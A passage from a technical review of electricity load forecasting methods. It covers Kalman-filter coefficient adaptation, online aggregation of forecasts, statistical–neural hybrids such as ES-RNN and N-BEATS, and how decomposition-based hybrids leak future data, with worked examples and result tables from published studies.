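The noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the random step has variance $Q$. The Kalman filter, a standard method from the 1960s, keeps an estimate of the coefficient together with a variance $P$ that measures how uncertain the estimate is. Each new observation changes the estimate by a fraction of the forecast error:

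$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+K\,(y-\theta x),\qquad K=\frac{Px}{Px^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the coefficient is 1, the model forecasts 1,100 MW, the actual load is 1,000 MW, and the noise has a standard deviation of 30 MW. If the coefficient is uncertain by 0.05, the filter lowers it to 0.93, and the same inputs would give a forecast of 1,023 MW the next day. If it is uncertain by only 0.01, the filter treats most of the error as noise and lowers the coefficient only to 0.989, which would give 1,088 MW.

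Each observation makes $P$ smaller, and each random step adds $Q$ to it. If $Q$ is zero, the estimate gradually settles and almost stops responding to new observations. A large $Q$ keeps it responsive but also makes it react to noise.

The same method works with many coefficients at once. For the linear regression and the autoregression, de Vilmarest and Goude let all the coefficients drift. For the additive model, they kept the shapes of the curves fixed and let each curve's multiplier drift. For the neural network, they froze every layer except the last, whose output is a weighted sum. The filter can't update a random forest this way, so they retrained the forest every day, which gave an MAE of 15.0 MW in the competition period.

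Someone still has to choose the size of the random steps. They tried several settings, including one called VIKING that estimates the variances as new data arrive. These are the MAEs in MW for the competition period, all with the intraday correction:

| Treatment of the coefficients | Auto-regression | Linear regression | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at their values from before 2020 | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
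| Updated, but assumed constant | 20.5 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| Assumed constant except for a break on 1 March 2020 | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Drifting, with variances fitted before 2020 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| The same, with a break on 1 March 2020 | 16.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Drifting, with one large variance for all | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Drifting, with variances estimated continually (VIKING) | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

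Without adaptation, the linear regression was one of the two worst models. Adaptation halved its error, from 22.8 to 11.2 MW, making it the best of the adapted models. The autoregression hardly improved, probably because it forecasts from recent load and so already follows changes in demand.

Some settings made the forecasts less accurate. Allowing the coefficients to jump once, in March 2020, and then assuming they stayed constant more than doubled the neural network's error, because demand kept changing after the first lockdown.

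### What aggregation added

De Vilmarest and Goude combined these forecasts with ML-Poly, the online rule that EDF's researchers often use, with separate weights for each hour of the day. They did this within each family of seven versions and for all 28 together:

| Members | Best member, MAE (MW) | Aggregation, MAE (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 autoregressions | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| 7 linear regressions | 11.2 | 11.4 |
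| 7 additive models | 12.4 | 11.7 |
| 7 neural networks | 12.3 | 11.9 |
| All 28 | 11.2 | 10.9 |

(For the best additive model, the paper gives 12.4 MW in one place and 12.7 in another. The aggregation beat both.)

Adaptation accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Replacing the fixed linear regression with the best adapted one reduced the error by 11.6 MW. Aggregating all 28 members reduced it by another 0.3 MW, which over 30 days could easily be due to chance. Within the autoregressive and linear families, aggregation did not beat the best member.

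However, the comparison with the best member understates the practical value of aggregation. The setting with one large variance did best in the competition period but not on the earlier data, so a forecaster might not have chosen it. The 28 members had a mean MAE of 16.9 MW, and the aggregation's error was 36% lower. Much of this gain came from shifting weight away from bad members, such as the network with an MAE of 35.4 MW. The paper does not include an equal-weight average of all 28 members, which would have shown how much the daily reweighting contributed.

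### Too many members and too many changes

De Vilmarest and Goude calculated the results for 28 members after the competition. During the competition, they had 72 candidates and found that using too many made the aggregation worse. They chose a subset by starting with an empty set and repeatedly adding the member that most reduced the error over the last month before the competition. The error fell sharply while the additions were diverse, then rose slowly as the set grew. This is consistent with ML-Poly's guarantee, which weakens as members are added.

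They began the contest with 18 members. One was the additive model run as if every day were a Saturday, an idea from earlier work on the French lockdown. Two others had a programming error that turned them into simple autoregressions. The 18 did not include the linear regression with one large variance, which had the lowest MAE of the 28 members in the later analysis.

If the team had kept this first aggregation for all 30 days, its MAE would have been 10.51 MW, 6% below that of the best of the 28 members. Instead they kept changing the method:

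- On 1 and 2 February they averaged the aggregation with a stacked random forest and a naive forecast that repeated recent load. The naive forecast made the results worse, so they removed it.
- On 5 February they lowered the forecast by hand, by about 4% at midday, because the same date had behaved unusually in the previous three years.
- On 8 February they used the linear regression with one large variance alone, because it had been by far the best member in the previous week.
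- They then went back to averaging with the stacked forest, dropped the forest after a day because it had been making the results worse, and brought it back for one Sunday.

The changes raised the MAE to 10.84 MW, which was still low enough to win. De Vilmarest and Goude concluded that they had judged members on too short a period, and wrote, "we should have trusted the aggregation's robustness". Donaldson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own changes between rounds.

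### The third-placed entry

The method in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (Ziel, 2021) came third. The organisers' test found no significant difference between the top three entries, so the ranking doesn't establish which of their methods was best.

Ziel adapted to recent demand more simply, by fitting each type of model on eight different lengths of history, from 28 days to about three years. The short histories contain only recent behaviour, and the long ones contain enough data to learn yearly patterns. The model types were exponential smoothing, autoregressions, additive models and regressions fitted by lasso, a method that sets many coefficients to zero. Gradient boosting and neural networks were less accurate and did not improve the combination, perhaps because most of the important effects in these data were linear.

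Before fitting the models, Ziel estimated how much holidays had changed past load and removed that effect. The organisers had supplied no holiday calendar, so Ziel found the dates in the load record. Ziel let the size of each holiday's effect depend on the difference in load between working days and Sunday in the week before, because holidays lowered demand less in 2020, when working-day demand was already lower.

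The Bernstein online aggregation rule then set separate weights for each hour of the next day, and Ziel smoothed them so that neighbouring hours had similar weights. Like the winners, Ziel added models to the combination one at a time. Five models worked best for the forecast of 1 February 2021. Three were lasso regressions, two fitted on about three years of data and one on less than three months. The other two were an additive model fitted on seven months of data and exponential smoothing. That day the additive model tended to forecast too little and exponential smoothing too much, so their errors partly cancelled.

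Over the 60 days used for selection, combining these five models gave an MAE about 10% lower than the best single model's. The winners' aggregation of 28 members improved on its best member by 3%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Ziel chose the five models on the same 60 days, which exaggerates the combination's gain. Weighting may also have helped more in Ziel's combination because its members had histories of different lengths. It could respond to a change in demand by moving weight towards the models with short histories, whereas in the winning entry the Kalman filter had already adapted most of the members.

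### France in 2020 and 2022

The winning method extended one that de Vilmarest, Goude and a colleague had developed for French load during the 2020 lockdown. That method let the coefficients of additive models change over time and combined the resulting forecasts. Wang, Goude and Yao's later test on the same lockdown, described above, also supports adapting the forecasts themselves, because correcting them lowered the error much more than reweighting them did.

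Unlike a lockdown, the French energy crisis of 2022 had no clear starting date. A method that must be given the date of the break is therefore less useful for such a crisis than ML-Poly, the rule researchers used for French demand at the time.

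## Hybrids of statistical models and neural networks

EDF's entry in the 2012 competition used a random forest to correct an additive model's errors. Many hybrids use a neural network to do the same. A newer design joins a statistical model and a network into one system and trains them together. Either kind of hybrid can be more accurate than its component models. But a plain average of those models can be too, and the studies described below don't compare their hybrids with one.

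### Forecasting another model's errors

Zhang (2003), in *Time series forecasting using a hybrid ARIMA and neural network model*, proposed the best-known version of the residual design. It treats load as the sum of a linear part and a nonlinear part, $y_t=L_t+N_t$, and handles them in turn:

1. Fit a linear model, such as ARIMA, to past load and compute its forecasts $\hat L_t$.
2. Subtract these from the actual load to get the model's errors, or residuals, $e_t=y_t-\hat L_t$.
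3. Train a neural network to forecast the next residual from the last few, $\hat e_t=f(e_{t-1},\dots,e_{t-q})$.
4. Add the two forecasts: $\hat y_t=\hat L_t+\hat e_t$.

Suppose the network has learned to add half of the previous day's error to the forecast. The table applies this rule to two sequences of errors that differ only in the sign of one day's error. Errors are actual load minus forecast, in MW.

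| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | MAE, days 2–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model's error, first sequence | +400 | +300 | +250 | +350 | 300 |
| Network's correction | – | +200 | +150 | +125 | |
| Hybrid's error | – | +100 | +100 | +225 | 142 |
| Linear model's error, second sequence | +400 | −300 | +250 | +350 | 300 |
| Network's correction | – | +200 | −150 | +125 | |
| Hybrid's error | – | −500 | +400 | +225 | 375 |

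The correction halves the errors in the first sequence, where they persist, but makes the forecast 25% worse in the second, where they don't.

### When a correction helps

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the linear model's errors, $k\sigma$ that of the corrections, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two. If both average zero, the variance of the hybrid's error is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+k^2-2\rho k\right).$$

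The correction lowers the error only if $\rho$ is greater than $k/2$. If the linear model's errors have a standard deviation of 1,000 MW and the corrections one of 300 MW, the result depends on the correlation as follows:

| Correlation between corrections and errors | Hybrid's RMSE (MW) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,044 |
| 0.15 | 1,000 |
| 0.30 | 954 |
| 0.50 | 889 |

If a statistical model's errors contain no pattern, a network trained on them will still fit the random variation in its training data and produce corrections that add noise to the forecast.

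When a linear model fits the data well, it leaves little for the network to learn, because the linear model already captures the linear relationships between past and future load. The network can still help if the remaining relationships are nonlinear, if it receives inputs that the linear model lacked, or if demand has changed since the linear model was fitted.

The errors also have to be known early enough to correct the forecast. Suppose a model's errors have a correlation of 0.9 from one hour to the next, and that this fades at a constant rate. One hour ahead, the best correction would cut the RMSE by 56%. Twenty-four hours ahead, the correlation is only 0.08, and the best correction would cut the RMSE by 0.3%. A hybrid that does well one hour ahead may therefore be no use for day-ahead forecasts.

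Finally, the network should learn from errors that resemble those it will have to correct. A model's errors on its own training data may not resemble them, which probably explains why a random forest made EDF's additive model worse in early 2020.

### Residual hybrids against their own parts

*Are ARIMA neural network hybrids better than single models?* (Taşkaya Temizel and Ahmad, 2005) notes that researchers generally favoured hybrids of ARIMA and neural networks over either model alone. *A Comparative Study of Autoregressive Neural Network Hybrids* (Taskaya-Temizel and Casey, 2005) tested that preference on nine monthly series of US retail sales and industrial production. None of the series measures electricity load, but the study compares each hybrid directly with its component models.

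They forecast the last 12 months of each series, one month ahead, with a linear autoregression, a neural network, and a hybrid in which a network forecast the autoregression's residuals. For each series they tried 256 network layouts and trained each one 30 times from different random starting weights. These are the RMSEs, with the mean of the 30 trainings for the network and the hybrid:

| Series | Autoregression | Network | Hybrid | Hybrid against the better part |
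|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 551.84 | 628.70 | 726.56 | +32% |
| Hardware | 25.75 | 35.70 | 25.39 | −1% |
| Clothing | 350.49 | 372.50 | 381.76 | +9% |
| Furniture | 179.65 | 173.10 | 173.03 | 0% |
| Bookstores | 111.17 | 91.51 | 99.33 | +9% |
| Durable goods | 2.72 | 2.91 | 2.71 | 0% |
| Fuels | 1.53 | 1.64 | 1.52 | −1% |
| Consumer goods | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.98 | +1% |
| Total production | 0.85 | 1.07 | 0.83 | −2% |

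The paper counts five series on which a single model beat the hybrid. The means it reports show only four, plus a near tie on the furniture series. The sizes of the differences matter more than the count. The hybrid beat the better of its two component models by at most about 2%, and lost to it by up to 32%.

Taskaya-Temizel and Casey plotted the autoregression's residuals next to the network's forecasts of them. The forecasts were further from the residuals than zero was, so making no correction would have been better. They also point out that the design assumes the linear and nonlinear parts are additive, which may be wrong if the relationship is, for example, multiplicative.

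They did not test a plain average of the autoregression and the network, but its RMSE could not have exceeded the mean of the two models' RMSEs. On the retail series that mean is 590, which is 7% above the autoregression's RMSE, whereas the hybrid's RMSE was 32% above it. If both models were unbiased, the average would have beaten the autoregression as long as the correlation between the two models' errors was below about 0.75.

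The comparison probably favours the networks and hybrids, because the researchers appear to have chosen the network layouts with the lowest error in the test months. Even without this bias, differences of 1% or 2% would be weak evidence that one model is better, because each series has only 12 test months.

The study also shows two ways of making a network or hybrid look better than it is. One is to report only the best training run. The network alone beat the autoregression on two series when judged by the mean of 30 runs, but on eight when judged by its best run. The other is to use a weak statistical model as the benchmark. For total production, an earlier study by Zhang and Qi had an RMSE of 8.94 with ARIMA and 0.85 with a hybrid, an apparent improvement of 90%, but Taskaya-Temizel and Casey's autoregression also achieved 0.85 without any network.

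### Training smoothing and a network together

The M4 competition of 2018 made the joint design well known. The winning entry, which Smyl (2020) describes in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks for time series forecasting*, combines exponential smoothing with a recurrent network. A recurrent network processes a series step by step and carries information from each step to the next. Smyl used a type called long short-term memory (LSTM).

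For monthly data, the smoothing part keeps a level $l_t$ and a seasonal factor $s_t$ for each month of the year, and updates both after each observation:

$$l_t=\alpha\frac{y_t}{s_t}+(1-\alpha)\,l_{t-1},\qquad s_{t+12}=\beta\frac{y_t}{l_t}+(1-\beta)\,s_t .$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how quickly the level and the seasonal factors change. The system divides recent observations by the current level and their seasonal factors, takes logarithms, and passes the results $x$ to the network. The network's output for $h$ months ahead then scales the forecast up or down:

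$$\hat y_{t+h}=e^{\text{NN}_h(x)}\times l_t\times s_{t+h}.$$

Suppose the level of a small country's demand was 1,000 GWh a month in November. December's seasonal factor is 1.10 and January's is 1.20, $\alpha$ is 0.2, and December's demand turns out to be 1,155 GWh.

1. Without its seasonal effect, December's demand is 1,155/1.10 = 1,050 GWh.
2. The new level is 0.2 × 1,050 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 1,010 GWh.
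3. Smoothing alone would forecast 1,010 × 1.20 = 1,212 GWh for January.
4. The network reads the last 12 adjusted months and returns 0.02. The final forecast is therefore about 2% higher, at 1,236 GWh.

If January's demand is actually 1,260 GWh, the forecast was 24 GWh too low. Training changes both the network's weights and the smoothing coefficients to reduce that error. For example, with an $\alpha$ of 0.4, the level would have been 1,020 GWh, and the same network output would have given a forecast of 1,249 GWh. The training algorithm calculates how each parameter affects the loss, adjusts them all slightly to lower it, and repeats this many times over the whole record.

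Each series has its own smoothing coefficients and starting seasonal factors, but all series share the network's weights, so the network can learn from thousands of series at once. Smyl argues that removing the seasonal pattern beforehand works less well, because methods for doing so tend to be least accurate at the end of the record, where accuracy matters most for the forecast.

Smyl's entry was nearly 10% more accurate than the organisers' combination of models. This is strong evidence for the whole system, since the organisers scored it on 100,000 series with hidden outcomes. It is weaker evidence for the hybrid design, because Smyl also averaged forecasts from several training runs, and the organisers' combination was not an average of Smyl's smoothing and network.

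### Monthly demand in 35 countries

In *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM and Exponential Smoothing Model for Mid-Term Electric Load Forecasting*, Dudek, Pełka and Smyl (2020) applied the M4 design to the monthly electricity demand of 35 European countries. The records covered 5 to 24 years, and the models forecast all 12 months of 2014 at once. In *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting*, Oreshkin, Dudek and colleagues (2020) then forecast the same months with N-BEATS, a neural network with no statistical model attached. The table gives the median and mean absolute percentage errors, averaged over the countries.

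| Model | Median error (%) | MAPE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 3.50 | 5.05 |
| ARIMA | 3.32 | 5.65 |
| LSTM | 3.73 | 6.11 |
| Joint hybrid of smoothing and LSTM | 2.74 | 4.48 |
| Kernel regression on similar past years | 2.84 | 5.00 |
| The same, with smoothing | 2.68 | 4.37 |
| N-BEATS | 2.55 | 3.78 |

The joint hybrid's MAPE was 11% below that of exponential smoothing and 27% below that of the LSTM. Some of the 27% comes from differences between the LSTM in the table and the network inside the hybrid. The LSTM had a simpler design and mostly default settings, and it was trained separately for each country, while the hybrid's network was trained on data from all 35.

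A simpler hybrid combines the kernel regression with exponential smoothing. It allows a cleaner comparison because the regression can also forecast the coming year alone, by averaging what followed similar years. In the hybrid, the regression forecasts only the shape of the year, and exponential smoothing forecasts the year's mean and spread. Dudek and colleagues tested four such pattern-matching models with and without smoothing. Smoothing lowered their MAPEs by 10% to 13% and a small neural network's by 9%, but made a sixth model slightly worse. All four pattern-matching hybrids were marginally more accurate than the joint hybrid, which has a much larger network.

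These simpler hybrids beat both of their component models, but a plain average might have done so too. Based on the reported RMSEs, an average of exponential smoothing and the kernel regression would have matched the hybrid of the two if their errors had a correlation of about 0.56. That is low for two forecasts of the same quantity, but possible for models this different.

The journal version of the study removed components of the joint hybrid one at a time, training each variant 30 times. Without exponential smoothing, the MAPE rose to 4.71%, roughly 4% to 7% above the full model's. Removing the shortcuts that pass information between the network's layers raised the MAPE to 4.74%. Without any averaging of trained copies, it was 4.48%, not significantly different from the full model's. A one-layer network also did as well as the original four-layer one.

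So smoothing helped here, but averaging didn't. The researchers suggest that averaging needs more data than 35 short series for its benefit to show. The journal version also reports no significant difference in MAPE between the joint hybrid and any of the pattern-matching models, including those without smoothing.

### A purely neural alternative

N-BEATS is a stack of blocks, each made of several simple layers. Each block reads the last 12 months and produces a partial forecast and a reconstruction of the part of the input it has accounted for. The system subtracts that reconstruction from the input and passes the rest to the next block. The final forecast is the sum of the partial forecasts. This resembles the residual design, except that every stage is a network and all the stages are trained together.

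N-BEATS had a mean absolute percentage error 16% below the joint hybrid's, a difference significant at the 1% level. Its median error was only 7% lower, so much of the advantage came from avoiding very large errors. N-BEATS was the most accurate model in 16 of the 35 countries, but it did poorly in Great Britain, with an average error of 8.1%, because demand there rose in 2014 after several years of decline.

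Oreshkin and colleagues trained N-BEATS on a version of MAPE itself, adjusted to reduce bias. With a more common loss function, its MAPE was 4.01%, so the choice of loss accounts for about a third of its lead over the hybrid.

The hybrid averaged 45 forecasts per country, from nine trained networks at five stages of training, and N-BEATS averaged the forecasts of 64 trained copies. Averaging made the N-BEATS results more consistent, reducing the standard deviation of the MAPE from 0.21 percentage points across single copies to 0.03 across groups of 64. The paper doesn't give the mean error of a single copy, so it doesn't show how much averaging improved accuracy.

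The result shows that a neural network can work without a statistical model, even on a small data set. But it covers only one year, and a country's 12 monthly forecasts tend to be wrong together, as they were for Great Britain.

### Hourly demand in 35 countries

In *ES-dRNN*, Smyl, Dudek and Pełka (2021) adapted the joint design to hourly load. They trained the model on load from 2016 and 2017 and forecast each day of 2018 for 35 European countries, without weather data. The network takes the past week's load as input and forecasts the next 24 hours. It also adjusts the smoothing coefficients each day, so the level and the weekly pattern can change faster at some times than at others.

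| Model | MAPE (%) | RMSE (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Same day of the previous week | 5.08 | 704 |
| ARIMA | 3.30 | 475 |
| Exponential smoothing | 3.11 | 439 |
| LSTM | 2.76 | 382 |
| Best other model, a pattern-matching network | 2.48 | 333 |
| Hybrid, one copy | 2.36 | 326 |
| Hybrid, average of 100 copies | 2.23 | 307 |

The average of 100 copies of the hybrid, which differed only in their random starting weights, had a MAPE 10% below that of the best competing model. About half of that advantage came from the hybrid's design and half from averaging. Comparing the average with single competing models therefore makes the design's advantage look about twice as large as it is.

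Averaging 100 copies lowered the RMSE by only 6%, which implies, by the correlation formula for averages, that the copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.89. Five copies would then already lower the RMSE by nearly 5%, consistent with the researchers' remark that five are often enough. The gain also casts doubt on the explanation for the monthly results, since this study had 35 series too, although each was far longer.

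Smyl and colleagues then removed components from the averaged version:

| Removed or replaced | MAPE (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.227 | – |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.267 | +1.8% |
| New type of recurrent cell, replaced by a standard LSTM cell | 2.245 | +0.8% |
| Inputs for the calendar and the level of demand | 2.286 | +2.6% |
| The same, and the input for the seasonal pattern | 2.345 | +5.3% |

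Removing any component raised the error, but removing the smoothing raised it by less than 2% in relative terms. The average of 100 networks without smoothing had an error of 2.27%, compared with 2.36% for a single copy of the complete hybrid. Averaging copies therefore reduced the error about three times as much as the smoothing, which is the statistical half of the hybrid. The study gives no significance tests for the removals, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

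Smoothing probably mattered less here than in the monthly study because the network's inputs included the day of the week, the day of the month and the week of the year, from which it could learn the seasonal pattern. The monthly network had no calendar inputs. Smyl similarly explains that smoothing was important in the M4 competition because the organisers supplied the series without dates. Load forecasters always know the date, so they may gain less from adding smoothing to a network than the M4 result suggests.

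Smoothing can also be too rigid. *Industrial Forecasting with Exponentially Smoothed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) tested forecasts of electricity load ten steps ahead. A recurrent network with exponential smoothing failed to adapt to the lower peaks at weekends, as did a plain recurrent network and a seasonal ARIMA model. Networks that could change their behaviour over time did adapt, which supports letting the smoothing coefficients vary, as the European hybrid does. Later versions of that hybrid keep this feature. *ES-dRNN with Dynamic Attention for Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Smyl, Dudek and Pełka, 2022) added a mechanism that weights the network's inputs, and *Any-Quantile Probabilistic Forecasting of Short-Term Electricity Demand* (2024) extended both the hybrid and N-BEATS to forecast any quantile.

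The hourly study did not test a plain average of exponential smoothing and the LSTM. Given the reported RMSEs, that average would have matched a single copy of the hybrid only if the correlation between the two models' errors was about 0.26 or lower. Correlations that low are rare, so the hybrid would probably have been more accurate. An average of the LSTM and the pattern-matching network would have been harder to beat. It would have matched the single hybrid at an error correlation of about 0.66, and the two models can be trained separately.

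## Hybrids that split demand into components, and the problem of leaked future data

Besides joining a statistical model to a neural network, researchers often build hybrids by splitting the load series into fast and slow components, forecasting each with its own model, and adding up the forecasts. Wang, Wu and Wang, in *Challenges in applying the empirical mode decomposition based hybrid algorithm*, note that this design is widely used for electricity load, wind speed and solar irradiation. The published errors are often very low, but many can't be trusted because the components given to the models already contained information about the hours to be forecast.

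Suppose the load is now 1,200 MW, made up of a slow component of 1,150 MW, a daily cycle of +80 MW and a fast component of −30 MW. For the next hour, the three models forecast 1,155, +65 and −5 MW, so the hybrid forecasts 1,215 MW. The split is meant to produce components that follow simpler patterns than the load itself and are easier to forecast. But the components' forecast errors also add up, and the fast component may be mostly noise that no model can predict.

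### Two ways to split a series

Empirical mode decomposition (EMD) finds the components from the peaks and troughs in the data, without any assumption about their frequencies. Safari, Price and Chung (2020), in *Analysis of Empirical Mode Decomposition-based Load and Renewable Time Series Forecasting*, set out the procedure:

1. Find every local peak and trough in the load record.
2. Draw one smooth curve through all the peaks and another through all the troughs. These are the upper and lower envelopes.
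3. At each hour, subtract the mean of the two envelopes from the load. If the envelopes are at 1,150 and 950 MW and the load is 1,080 MW, the result is +30 MW.
4. Repeat the first three steps on the result until the mean of its envelopes is close to zero everywhere. This gives the fastest component.
5. Subtract that component from the load, and apply the whole procedure to the remainder to get the next, slower component.
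6. Stop when the remainder only rises or only falls, or after a set number of components.

The components and the final remainder add up to the original load. A year of hourly data gives at most about 13 components.

EMD is sensitive to noise because small disturbances can create or remove a peak. Ensemble EMD addresses this by adding random noise to the load, splitting the noisy series, repeating this many times and averaging the results. A later version adds each noise series to the load once and subtracts it once, so that the noise cancels in the averaging.

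Variational mode decomposition (VMD) finds all the components at once. The forecaster chooses how many, and the algorithm concentrates each one around its own frequency, such as one cycle a day. It looks for components that add up to the load and have the narrowest total range of frequencies. A second setting controls how heavily it penalises a wide range.

### How the future gets into a component

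The simplest way to split a series is with a centred moving average. Take the mean load over three hours, the hour before, the hour itself and the hour after, as the slow component. The rest is the fast component. Here are two days with the same load up to noon, in MW:

| | 11:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 | Slow component at noon | Fast component at noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 980 | 1,000 | 1,080 | 1,020 | −20 |
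| Second day | 980 | 1,000 | 960 | 980 | +20 |

At noon nobody can tell the two days apart, but their components already differ. A model that receives the slow component can calculate the load at 13:00 exactly by multiplying the component by three and subtracting the loads at 11:00 and noon. For the first day, that gives 3 × 1,020 − 980 − 1,000 = 1,080 MW. Any regression or neural network can learn this rule from the training data.

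Slower components can reveal load further ahead. With a centred 25-hour average, the change in the slow component from 11:00 to noon is the load at the following midnight minus the load at 23:00 the previous evening, divided by 25. A model with that component can therefore calculate the load 12 hours ahead.

EMD has the same problem, though less obviously. Load at noon is a peak only if load is lower at 13:00, and the upper envelope at noon depends on the height of the next peak, which may not come until evening. VMD works on the frequencies in the whole record, so any later observation can change a component's earlier values. Models can't recover future load from these components by simple subtraction, but they can still learn to use the information about the future that the components contain.

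Wang and Wu found in *On practical challenges of decomposition-based hybrid forecasting algorithms* (2016) that a few new observations can change the components considerably. Niyogi (2023) shows this effect in *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning*, using a wavelet method to split Indian monsoon rainfall into components. Moving the end of the record from 1901 to 1902, and then to 1903, visibly changed one component's values for earlier years.

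### The SaskPower experiment

Safari and colleagues measured how much this matters for load. They used hourly load from January 2015 to January 2016 at SaskPower, the electricity utility of Saskatchewan, Canada, where two of the three work. They forecast one hour ahead from past load alone, with 80% of the data for training and validation and 20% for testing.

They used two kinds of model. An extreme learning machine is a neural network that keeps random weights in its hidden layer and fits only the output weights. Support vector regression fits a curve while ignoring errors below a set size. They tested each under three conditions:

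- They split the whole record with the paired-noise version of EMD, then divided the components into training and test data.
- They split only the training data at first. They then added the test hours one at a time and split the record again at each step, as a utility would have to do in real time.
- They did not split the load at all.

| Condition | Extreme learning machine, MAPE (%) | RMSE (MW) | Support vector regression, MAPE (%) | RMSE (MW) |
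|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record split first | 0.58 | 21.6 | 0.68 | 24.7 |
| Split as in real time | 3.21 | 120.5 | 2.77 | 105.7 |
| No splitting | 1.18 | 44.0 | 1.12 | 43.8 |

Splitting the whole demand record into components in advance appeared to lower the MAPE by 51% for one model and 40% for the other. Under real-time conditions, splitting made the MAPE about 2.5 times as large as without it. A utility that chose the hybrid based on the first test would have made its forecasts much less accurate.

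The same pattern appeared for the output of a 20 MW wind farm. Splitting the whole record first gave the lowest errors, and splitting in real time gave an RMSE 41% to 49% higher than not splitting.

The load test covers one utility and only a few months of test data. It also did not specially treat the end of the record, where the next peak or trough is unknown, although Safari and colleagues conclude that this is necessary. The experiment is strong evidence against the usual way of testing these hybrids, but it does not rule out that a more careful version could help.

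### Why dividing the record first is not enough

One remedy is to divide the record into training and test periods before splitting it into components. This keeps test data out of the training components but leaves two problems.

If the researcher then splits demand for the whole test period into components all at once, each component still depends on later hours within that period. The slow component at noon on a test day, for example, includes the load at 13:00, so the measured error is still too low. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *VMDNet*, point out that some studies leak future data in this way even though they divided the data before splitting it into components.

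If the researcher splits the whole training period into components at once but splits the test data hour by hour, the measured error reflects real use, but the model has learned a rule that relies on future data. In the moving-average example, it has learned to multiply the slow component by three and subtract the last two loads. In real use, the load at 13:00 is missing, so the forecaster has to guess it to compute the average, and the model then returns that guess. If the forecaster repeats the noon value of 1,000 MW, the slow component is 993.3 MW and the model forecasts 1,000 MW. If the forecaster extends the trend from 11:00 to noon, the model forecasts 1,020 MW.

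This probably explains why splitting demand in real time gave worse forecasts at SaskPower than not splitting it. The models were trained on components from the middle of the record, which were calculated using later load, but had to forecast from components at the end, before any later load was available.

### Walk-forward splitting

The solution is to treat every training example as if it were a real forecast. Gao, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning*, call this walk-forward decomposition. For a forecast made at noon, it works as follows:

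1. Take a window of load that ends at noon.
2. Split that window alone into components.
3. Give the model the most recent part of each component, with the load at 13:00 as the value to predict.
4. Move forward an hour and split the new window from scratch.
5. Train the model on the examples from the training period, and prepare its inputs in exactly the same way in the test period.

The components at the end of each window are still distorted, but in the same way in training and in use, so the model can learn how much to rely on them.

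Niyogi proposes a variant that keeps only the last value of each component from each decomposition. These values form series that never change when new data arrive. Gao and colleagues describe training a simple model to extend the load record a little into the future, then splitting the extended record. Some neural networks avoid the problem by separating trend from seasonal pattern only within the window they receive as input. *A Hybrid Loss Framework for Decomposition-based Time Series Forecasting Methods* (2024) describes several, including DLinear and FEDformer.

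Other steps can also leak future data. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) sets a strict standard, under which the value to be forecast must not influence the inputs, the scaling, the decomposition or the choice of model. Scaling load by the highest value in the whole record, for example, leaks the height of the test period's peak if the maximum falls in that period.

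Walk-forward splitting takes more computing, since a year of hourly forecasts needs 8,760 decompositions instead of one. The extra computing is rarely a serious obstacle now. VMDNet's decomposition, for example, takes less than two milliseconds per forecast on powerful hardware.

### What splitting adds when nothing leaks

Splitting a window of past load into components adds no information, because the components are calculated from numbers the model could have received directly. It can only make patterns easier to learn. Gains should therefore be modest when no future data leaks in, and studies of load forecasting without leakage have found modest gains.

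Gao and colleagues tested a network on 20 series of half-hourly load, covering five Australian states in January, April, July and October 2020. The network keeps random weights in its hidden layers and averages a forecast from each layer. Adding walk-forward wavelet components to its inputs lowered the RMSE in 18 of the 20 series, and by about 3% on average across all 20. The changes ranged from a 10% reduction to a 2% increase.

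The statistical test found no significant difference between the two versions, but it compared 15 models at once, so it had little power to detect a small difference. If the series were independent, chance would produce a result as lopsided as 18 out of 20 less than one time in a thousand. But the series aren't fully independent, because neighbouring states share weather. Each test also covers only about six days.

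VMDNet forecasts much further ahead. It splits the last 336 hours of load with VMD, passes each component through its own neural network and merges the results with another small network. Feng and colleagues tested it on hourly demand in Poland, New England and New South Wales from 2021 to mid-2024, at horizons of 96, 192 and 336 hours. It had the lowest errors in eight of the nine cases. Some margins were small. For Poland at 192 hours, its mean squared error was 0.217, against 0.222 for the next best model, and both models' errors varied between training runs by more than that difference.

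They then removed parts of the system and repeated the Polish test at 336 hours. The mean squared errors are averages over five training runs and have no unit because the load was rescaled.

| Version | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.231 |
| Without information on each component's frequency | 0.244 |
| Without decomposition, one network | 0.249 |
| With decomposition, but one network for all components | 0.274 |
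| The same, without frequency information | 0.287 |

Removing the decomposition raised the mean squared error by 7.8%, from 0.231 to 0.249. The complete system's RMSE was about 4% lower, a gain similar to the average in Australia and much smaller than the apparent halving of error in the SaskPower test, which leaked future data.

Splitting the load and then feeding the merged components to a single network was worse than not splitting it, so the benefit depended on having a separate network for each component. This makes it harder to tell how much of the gain comes from decomposition, because the complete system has several networks and the version without decomposition has only one. Feng and colleagues did not test an average of several networks trained on unsplit load. In the European hourly study described earlier, averaging 100 copies of a hybrid lowered its RMSE by 6%, so a plain average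 might have matched or beaten the gain from decomposition.

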